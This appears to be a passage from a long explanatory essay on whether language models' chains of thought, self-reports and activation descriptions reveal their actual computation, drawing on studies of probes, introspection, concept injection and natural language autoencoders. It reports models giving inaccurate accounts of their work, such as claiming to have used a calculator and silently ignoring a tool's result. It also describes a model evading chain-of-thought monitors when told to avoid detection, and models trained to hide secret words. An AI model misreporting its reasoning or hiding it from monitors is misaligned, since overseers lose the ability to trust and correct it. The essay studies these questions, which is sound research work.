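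On questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the other language model could find an answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such text *performative*. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers began near chance and improved at almost the same rate as the other model's readings of the text. The gap between forced answers and readings on these questions was larger for GPT-OSS-120B, but still smaller than on the recall questions.

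A probe may pick up information that a model has but doesn't use, as the study of parasite features showed. The forced answers avoid this problem because the model produces them. But they don't show that the remaining text was an act, because the model may have been checking an answer it had already guessed. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence, however, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. On the easy questions, at least, most of the later text contributed little to the answers.

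Even meaningless tokens can help a model, because each token gives it another position at which to compute activations. Levy and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Jacob Pfau and others, note that this added capacity is the same whatever the token means. So if a model does better after writing a chain of thought, that doesn't show that it used the meaning of what it wrote.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the meaning of written reasoning matters by training small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned only from mazes and correct paths. Others also learned to first write a *trace*, a list of the squares that the standard search algorithm A\* explores, in order. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze with the trace of an unrelated one. Traces follow strict rules, so a program could check every step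 of a model's trace.

| What the model learned from | Correct paths | Correct paths that followed a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | None written |
| Paths and matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved slightly more mazes than the models trained on matching traces, and they did much better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. Writing a trace evidently helped, but not because the trace was a correct search of the maze being solved.

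Further training can also make a model's answers more accurate while making its traces less valid. Valmeekam and colleagues took a model that had learned from matching traces of another kind of maze and trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to good answers. Its rate of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

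These results undermine the argument that because writing the steps improves the answer, the steps mean to the model what they mean to us. But a trace that is invalid as a search of the maze may still be a faithful account of what the model did, just as a pupil who makes a slip in her working and still gets the right answer may have shown exactly what she did. The models were also small, and the researchers had deliberately trained some of them on irrelevant traces. Language models learn from text in which the steps are usually relevant to the problem, so their chains of thought may mean something much closer to what they appear to mean.

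### When a model has to write the steps down

Some tasks take more steps than a model can carry out before producing a token, so it has to store intermediate results in its text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes the argument that on hard enough tasks the text becomes a necessary part of the computation, so people who read it can learn what the model is doing. AI safety researchers hope to use this text to catch a model planning something harmful. They call the extent to which the text reveals what the model is doing *monitorability*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere call monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity".

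In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the argument. It gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

Some clues simply stated the answer. Others were puzzles, such as an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the emails, the target answer is the pasta's original length plus 4, or 15. METR also measured how confidently each model could work out a clue without writing anything first.

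In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written steps. METR found only three of these in which the model might have failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue, and was not certain of those. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. METR illustrates the difference with an invented text in which a model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, works out 16, and later adds 7 to get 23. The text gives a false account of where the calculation came from but shows the calculation itself, so METR counts it as faithful by the looser standard and unfaithful by the stricter one. By the stricter standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

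The invented text shows that a few lines of written reasoning can include both a step in the computation and a separate report on it. The model probably uses "16" as an intermediate result, and an English reader would understand it correctly. The remark about the dream is a false report.

METR also used another language model to detect whether a model had used a clue, giving it only the problem, the chain of thought and the answer. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which a model had solved the problem without one. It did almost as well when the clue was so simple that the model didn't need to write anything to use it. A text can therefore be good evidence of what influenced an answer even if it is not a truthful account of it.

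METR instructed the models to use the clues because they often ignored them otherwise, and this instruction may have made the models mention the clues more often. The argument from necessity shows only that the intermediate results must be somewhere in the tokens, not that they must be in plain English. For example, the program that added 10 to every number also needed its list. METR admits that nothing guarantees readable steps. Their readability in its experiments depended on those models and how developers had trained them, so it could change.

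OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. It has seen no sign that the model hides its reasoning in a code. The decline makes an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of what led to the answer, but it doesn't confirm that the tokens have a private meaning.

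The necessity argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a *looped transformer*, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they were worried less about Astra than that other companies may follow its example and take the technique further. A model that can carry out more steps between tokens has to write fewer of them down, so METR's finding would apply to fewer tasks.

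## Can a model report what it is computing?

In the exchange about 36 + 59, the model says that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The exchange comes from a real experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Anthropic's researchers also traced the features that led to the answer. These suggested a different method. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes it, the model combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit:

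1. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. Together these favour 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The model doesn't need to carry a digit to do this. Its estimate can be off by several units because the last digit will correct it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such a guide.

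The researchers also intervened on the last-digit path. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in some texts that don't mention addition, such as citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. (Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995.) When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is good evidence that the path controls the last digit, but it doesn't show whether the model carries, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce a carry.

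A more informative experiment would be to replace the feature in 36 + 59 with one for numbers ending in 1 and 3. The model would answer 84 if it adds by carrying, because 1 + 3 leaves nothing to carry, and 94 if it combines an estimate near 92 with a final digit of 4.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The trace is therefore better evidence that the two paths exist than that the model performs no carry elsewhere.

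### Which description makes the explanation false?

If the trace is complete, "I added the ones" is roughly true and "I carried the 1" is false. A feature does combine the 6 and the 9, but it passes on only that the sum ends in 5, not that it is 15. The tens digit comes from the estimate, and nothing from the last-digit path reaches it.

We could make the explanation true by making it vaguer. "I combined the last digits with information about the size of the numbers" describes both carrying and what the model did. But it is true only because it leaves out the step that the model described incorrectly.

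We could also keep the model's words and translate them more loosely. For example, "the carry" could mean the answer's tens digit minus the two tens digits in the question (9 − 3 − 5 = 1). For sums below 100, this variable has the right value whenever the model gives the right answer. But we calculate it from the answer, so it can't have helped to produce the answer. A cleverer translation might survive interventions too, but by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, a similar translation would exist for a model that had memorized its sums.

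So if the variables in the explanation have to be ones the model uses, the explanation is false at the level of detail at which people normally talk about arithmetic.

### What would count as introspection?

Even an accurate explanation would not have shown that the model can observe its own processing, because anyone who knows how schools teach addition could have written the same explanation after reading "36 + 59 = 95". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria that a self-report has to meet.

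| Criterion | What it requires | A self-report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims to know something it does not know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state it describes were different | A model calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training |
| Internality | The state affects the description without going through text the model has already written | A model rereads its own strange replies and infers that someone has manipulated it |
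| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely put the state into words | A model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" because researchers have stimulated it to say that word |

To test grounding, Lindsey needed an internal state that he could switch on and off, and used a method called *concept injection*. For the concept of dust, it works as follows:

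1. He records a model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about dust", and subtracts the average for other words. The difference is a vector that represents dust.
2. He tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. He adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model answers.
4. Another language model judges the answer. To succeed, the model has to say that it notices a thought, identify the concept correctly, and notice the thought before it has mentioned the word. The answer must also be coherent.

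Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. The production models Lindsey tested gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests gave many false positives, as did base models, which have learned only to predict text. No base model named injected concepts more often than it gave false positives.

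Lindsey tested whether an injected vector simply makes a model more likely to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether a vector for a concept such as dust makes the model more likely to talk about dust, and so to claim it detects a thought as a way of bringing dust up. For this test, he used a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

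Most trials failed, though. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. It did much worse when Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that case, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. He also warns that models embellish. If a model says that a thought about dust feels intrusive, the experiment supports only the claim that the thought is about dust.

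Another of his experiments produced self-reports that were grounded but false. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then made it appear to have answered "bread", which was unrelated to the sentence. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model's answer depended on its earlier activations, as grounding requires, but it was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

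### Detecting a change and locating it

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two objections to experiments of this kind. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that a general ability to detect anomalies could explain the results, without any separate process that represents the model's own state. Hahami and colleagues found that when a model is asked whether something has changed, its answer partly reflects a general shift towards yes.

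Zou and colleagues therefore used a harder test. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and they inject a vector at one of them or at none. The text is the same every time. The model has to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers take its answer from the scores for the first token it would write, so it can't use its own words as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

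| Model | Right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens. The labels mattered a lot for Llama, which correctly answered "none" 96.7% of the time with letters in alphabetical order but only 13.3% with digits in random order. The rates for finding the position would be lower for an arbitrary concept, since Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Vectors of the same size in random directions did not work, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change.

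The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. A set of 32 in the middle layers, which they call *gate heads*, influences whether the model reports any position. One or two *router heads* in a later layer influence which position it reports. To separate the two roles, they copied outputs from two other runs into a run without an injection. The gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

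They also restored the gate heads' normal outputs in a run with an injection. The models then answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads' outputs still came from a run with an injection. So a model can have information about where a change was made without reporting it.

Zou and colleagues think that detecting an anomaly inside oneself is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence of something further. Their disagreement doesn't affect whether the reports are true, because the definition of introspection doesn't change whether someone altered the sixth token.

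### Knowing oneself and knowing similar models

In ordinary use, nobody injects anything into the model, and it may describe itself correctly without any inside information. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models predicted themselves better than other models trained to predict them did. Binder's team took this as evidence that a model has privileged access to itself.

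In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for privileged access in judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) says that similarity between models largely explained a model's advantage in reporting on itself. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Similarly, a woman may guess her twin's order in a restaurant better than a stranger could, without access to her twin's mind. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better, but he attributes this to the concepts they have learned and doesn't think it requires awareness of their own processing.

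In another paper, Song and colleagues consider a model that tries to infer its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. If the model rereads its own text and infers from its oddness that the temperature is high, the temperature has caused the report. But any other reader could have drawn the same conclusion, so they argue that introspection requires privileged access as well as a causal link. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that such access is hard to define for something that people can copy exactly. A copy could compute whatever the original computes, so a fair comparison between the model and an outside observer would have to limit the observer's computation or information.

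This objection is weaker against concept injection. The prompt is the same whichever concept Lindsey injects, so an observer who sees only the prompt can't predict a correct answer, however similar the observer is to the model.

### When people explain their own choices

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no. Psychologists call such sincere but made-up explanations *confabulation*.

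Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what influences a choice, such as the quality of the knit. In several studies, observers who had only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Song and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared models. Claude's explanation of its sum also fits the pattern, since almost anyone would guess "carry the 1".

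Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can accurately report information they are paying attention to, if they do so during a task or immediately afterwards. Their reports are less reliable when a researcher asks about something they never attended to, or asks for reasons. For example, someone multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can state each intermediate result as she gets to it, but she probably can't say how she knows that 4 × 6 is 24, because she simply remembers it.

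It's unclear what it would mean for a language model to attend to its own state in this sense. (The "attention" in attention heads is only a technical term.) A model that explains an earlier answer can still use the activations that led to it, so the information may still be available. But those activations may represent only that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5. They need not represent the fact that the model is estimating, just as the woman's memory that 4 × 6 is 24 doesn't include how memory works.

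### Questions that change the state

Ericsson and Simon also worried that asking people to report on a process could change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found a large effect of this kind in eight language models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They had each model hold 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, and trained probes for four states they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each response, they asked the model to rate one of the states, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

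The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. When the probe's score for the preceding response was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For the probe's score at the start of the model's answer, the increase was 0.09 to 0.33. Over a conversation, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probes' scores for the same states fell.

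Martorell and Bianchi measured how asking the rating question changed the model's probe scores. They compared scores at the start of its answer with scores at the start of its next response when the conversation continued without the question. The scores typically differed by about three standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous response had an equally large effect, so mentioning feelings did not cause the difference.

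When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, however, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which suggests that the models use the information the probes detect. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32. A model's rating of itself was also related almost as closely to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant".

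The probes may be part of the problem. They might measure the mood of the text rather than a state of the model, and the score at the start of the answer could partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Even so, a rating that doesn't follow the mood of the model's last response is a poor measure of the model's state before the question. The rating can depend on an internal state and still be weak evidence about the state in question.

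### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training never shows a language model what its activations were, so the model gets little practice at describing them. Geiping trained models to do this and calls the resulting ability *proprioception*, after the sense that tells people where their limbs are, because someone else can check the model's reports.

He used *mixture-of-experts* models, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The correct answer changes as training changes the weights, so Geiping recorded it afresh at every step. He compared the trained model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer for the same token and layer. These are the results for a model with 32 experts per layer:

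| What the question asks for | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked expert | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| The nearest other word with the same top expert | 19.8% | 35.7% |
| The top expert's share of the routing weight | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| The likeliest next token, leaving out the one that actually followed | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| The layer after which the top prediction stopped changing | 40.2% | 42.1% |

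An expert's number is only a label, like a token's, so engineers could renumber the experts without changing the model's output. Renumbering wouldn't change whether two nearby words go to the same expert, and the trained model did better than the lookup table on that question too.

It isn't clear that the model reads the router's decision directly. Sometimes two experts are almost tied, and tiny rounding differences determine which one the router picks for the same text. The model could usually name one of the two, but was no better than chance at identifying which one the router had picked. When Geiping replaced the top expert with a random one, the model also did no better than chance at naming the replacement, though it did better with other changes to the routing. It may therefore be inferring the router's normal choice from the same information the router uses. Such an answer is usually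 accurate and depends on the model's activations, but it may not depend on the decision itself.

Accurate self-reports can also appear without any training in self-report. Atkinson and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The training examples showed which product each character should prefer, but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

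| Training steps | Correlation of its choices with the assigned weights | Correlation of its self-reports with its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. In the later version, the information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this information has to appear early enough for the parts of the network that produce descriptions to use it. In a smaller model, training only the early layers also made the self-reports more accurate.

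A correlation of 0.83 shows that the model's reports are accurate, but not that they are grounded, because the model could have learned the weights twice, once for choosing and once for describing its choices. The researchers therefore built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to self-report. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, so the accurate models relied more on the same parameters for both tasks. But the two groups overlapped, and an accurate model with low similarity might be confabulating reports that happen to be right.

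### Reporting a state and reporting an algorithm

Researchers seem able to check a model's report of a state just by intervening. They can inject the concept "dust" into its activations, move it or leave it out, and see whether the report changes. Checking a report of an algorithm also seems to require an agreed level of detail, because an algorithm is a pattern of dependence among several states, and researchers first have to decide which activations count as those states.

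But reports of states also require some agreement about what state the model is in. That is easy to reach when researchers have put the state there, or when engineers have built it into the model, as they did with the experts. It is harder for "interest", because Martorell and Bianchi had to train a probe to measure it. Someone who thinks the probe measures something else can reject their conclusions without disputing any of their numbers.

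But some of a model's claims about its method are false at every level of detail. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

The characters' preferences fall in between. Suppose the model has learned a weight of 100 for a hotel's rating and −50 for its noise. On scales from 0 to 1, hotel A scores 0.8 for rating and 0.7 for noise, and hotel B scores 0.6 and 0.4. The model could work out a total for each hotel, getting 80 − 35 = 45 for A and 60 − 20 = 40 for B, and choose the higher. Or it could multiply the differences between the hotels' scores by the weights, getting 20 − 15 = 5 in favour of A. The two methods always lead to the same choice. The model's choices are therefore enough to confirm the report "I gave rating twice as much weight as noise", which is true of both methods. But the test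 used by Atkinson and colleagues inferred the weights from choices alone, so it couldn't confirm "I gave each hotel a total and compared them", which is true only of the first method.

To check the claim about totals, researchers would have to look for the totals in the activations. They would have to agree on a grain and on which alignment maps to allow, since with an unrestricted map they might find totals even in a model that used only differences. They would also have to check that the model needs the states they find. Then they could change hotel B's total from 40 to 50 and see whether the model switches to B.

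The same procedure would work for addition. Suppose Claude had said that it estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. Researchers could test whether this explanation was accurate by swapping in the feature for numbers ending in 1 and 3, since the answer should become 94. To test whether the explanation was grounded, they would have to make the model add in another way, perhaps by further training on carrying alone, and see whether its explanation changed as well.

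## Can a model's activations be translated into English?

A model's self-report may be only a plausible guess, so researchers have also tried to get English descriptions directly from its activations. The best-known tool is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

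### From an activation to text and back

Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so there is no answer key for training a model to describe it. Anthropic explains that its researchers therefore train a second copy of the model to work backwards from the description. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on a text and record the activation *h* at one position in one layer.
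2. One copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives *h* in the place where a word's vector would normally go, along with instructions to describe it. It writes a description *z*.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It reads *z* and produces a vector *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns from the difference between the two vectors, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

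The usual measure is the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if they are perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models each read a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims in the descriptions are true.

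The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the description is readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used two methods to keep it readable. First, before the main training, they had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many snippets of text, guessing what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. Second, during the main training, they penalized the verbalizer more the further its choice of words drifted from what it had learned from the summaries. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

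### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

To test whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses, the researchers returned to an earlier finding that Claude plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it began the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

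The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. So the Opus autoencoder may have been reading a layer where the plan has less influence.

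Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", regardless of what it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) contained code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of the model's activations, and steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The set-up was fragile, and they could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

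### Finding a state and describing it wrongly

Šekrst and Geld object that the training score measures only whether a description has enough information to identify an activation. Suppose a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state, and the second half describes its role. If the first half is enough to reconstruct the activation, the truth of the second half doesn't affect the score. Replacing the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

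In an extreme case, the two copies could share a private code. Suppose one activation occurs when a sum has a carry and another when it doesn't. A verbalizer could write "no carry" for the first and "carry" for the second, as long as the reconstructor had learned to turn "no carry" back into the activation for a carry. Every description would be wrong, and every activation would come back correctly. More generally, let *V* be a verbalizer, *R* its reconstructor, and π any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one. Then

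*R*(π<sup>−1</sup>(π(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

so a verbalizer that writes π(*V*(*h*)), paired with a reconstructor that first undoes π, has exactly the same error as the original pair.

As with the AND/OR gate, the choice of labels is free, because the error depends only on whether the two copies use their labels consistently. Neither description of the gate was mistaken, since 0 and 1 had no meaning apart from the labelling. But "no carry" already has a meaning in English, so one pair of copies is wrong here, and the training score can't show which. The supervised start and the penalty favour ordinary English, but they tie the verbalizer's words to Claude's summaries of the text, which Claude wrote without any evidence about what the activations do.

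*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a real case close to this one. The researchers trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, starting with supervised training on false descriptions written by Claude. The autoencoder explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 after a normal start, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. For example, it described a passage about exercise machines as being about a book. Its descriptions still stayed near the right topic and often quoted the last token correctly, which may have provided much of the information, so they weren't a pure code. The model was also small, and even after a normal start only 7.6% of the claims were plausible by the end of training.

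Autoencoders with a normal start don't seem to develop a private code. Reconstructions became only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Denamganaï (2026) likewise found in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that rewording a description hardly affected how well it matched its activation.

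The same study found that a description can identify its activation without helping to separate true claims from false ones. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to score how well descriptions matched an activation. The activation's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it outscored a copy of itself with one false claim edited in only 60.2% of the time. That isn't clearly better than guessing, given 35 test items and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. These false claims were about the conversation, which a reader could check. The study did not test claims about the model's own processing.

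### The developers' replies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is accurate. They advise reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, because the verbalizer often invents details. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. According to the Alignment Forum post, 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

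The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false but related claim also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. We would expect both results if the score rises with closeness to the right topic, since true claims are usually the closest.

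Others have tried to reduce the invented details in these descriptions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds details that the input text doesn't support. Chen's alternative, which models the whole range of activations that fit a description, slows the growth of such details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits descriptions claim by claim, but explicitly leaves aside whether they describe the model's later computation.

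The developers rely on other methods for claims about processing. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.

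In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of evidence but point out that it comes from the second method. In the rhyme experiment, the word "mouse" picked out a different region of activations, and steering showed that this region affects the rhyme. A word that picked out the same region but misdescribed it would have scored just as well. They also note that the reward experiment does not show whether the model had a belief about rewards or merely represented its instructions.

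Their objection is most serious where no second method can settle the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to detect when Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so they varied conditions that should affect it. The descriptions referred to testing more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and tended to do so less when prompts were more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested also had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state encoding how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, without being a belief about anything.

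Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions against the model's behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. Another language model then had to judge from the description alone whether the mark had misled Qwen. Its judgements improved during the first 100 rounds of the autoencoder's training but not afterwards. On another test, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

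Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That would make sense, because an activation's role depends on how the rest of the network responds to it, which a description of the activation alone may not reveal.

Šekrst and Geld therefore propose routinely testing the characterizing part of a description. A researcher would edit that part and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstructed vector didn't change, she would mark the claim as unverified. If it did, she would steer the model with the difference between the old and new vectors and check whether the model's behaviour changed as the claim implies.

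### Questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) avoid private codes in *Activation Oracles* by training on questions with known answers. An *activation oracle* is a version of the model that receives activations together with an English question, such as whether a film review is positive. Other training questions are about the system prompt or the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded. The oracle can't use "positive" to mean negative, because its answers would then be wrong.

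However, an oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes such models hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The word wasn't in the prompt either, so reconstructing the prompt would not reveal it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model secretly followed instructions it had received in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method.

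Researchers can check the oracle's English against the planted secret because they already know the word. The model's hints show that it uses the word, but they don't establish that the activations the oracle reads are the ones that produce the hints. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up verification by targeted intervention. Researchers also can't check the oracle this way on ordinary models, which have no planted secret.

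A wrong answer may be hard to recognise, because oracles' answers are often guesses given without any sign of doubt. The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle may answer yes because that sounds plausible. The autoencoder that mentioned Russian had received no such prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%.

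### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from what activations do. They measure how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and position *t* would affect the model's final vector at that position and later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

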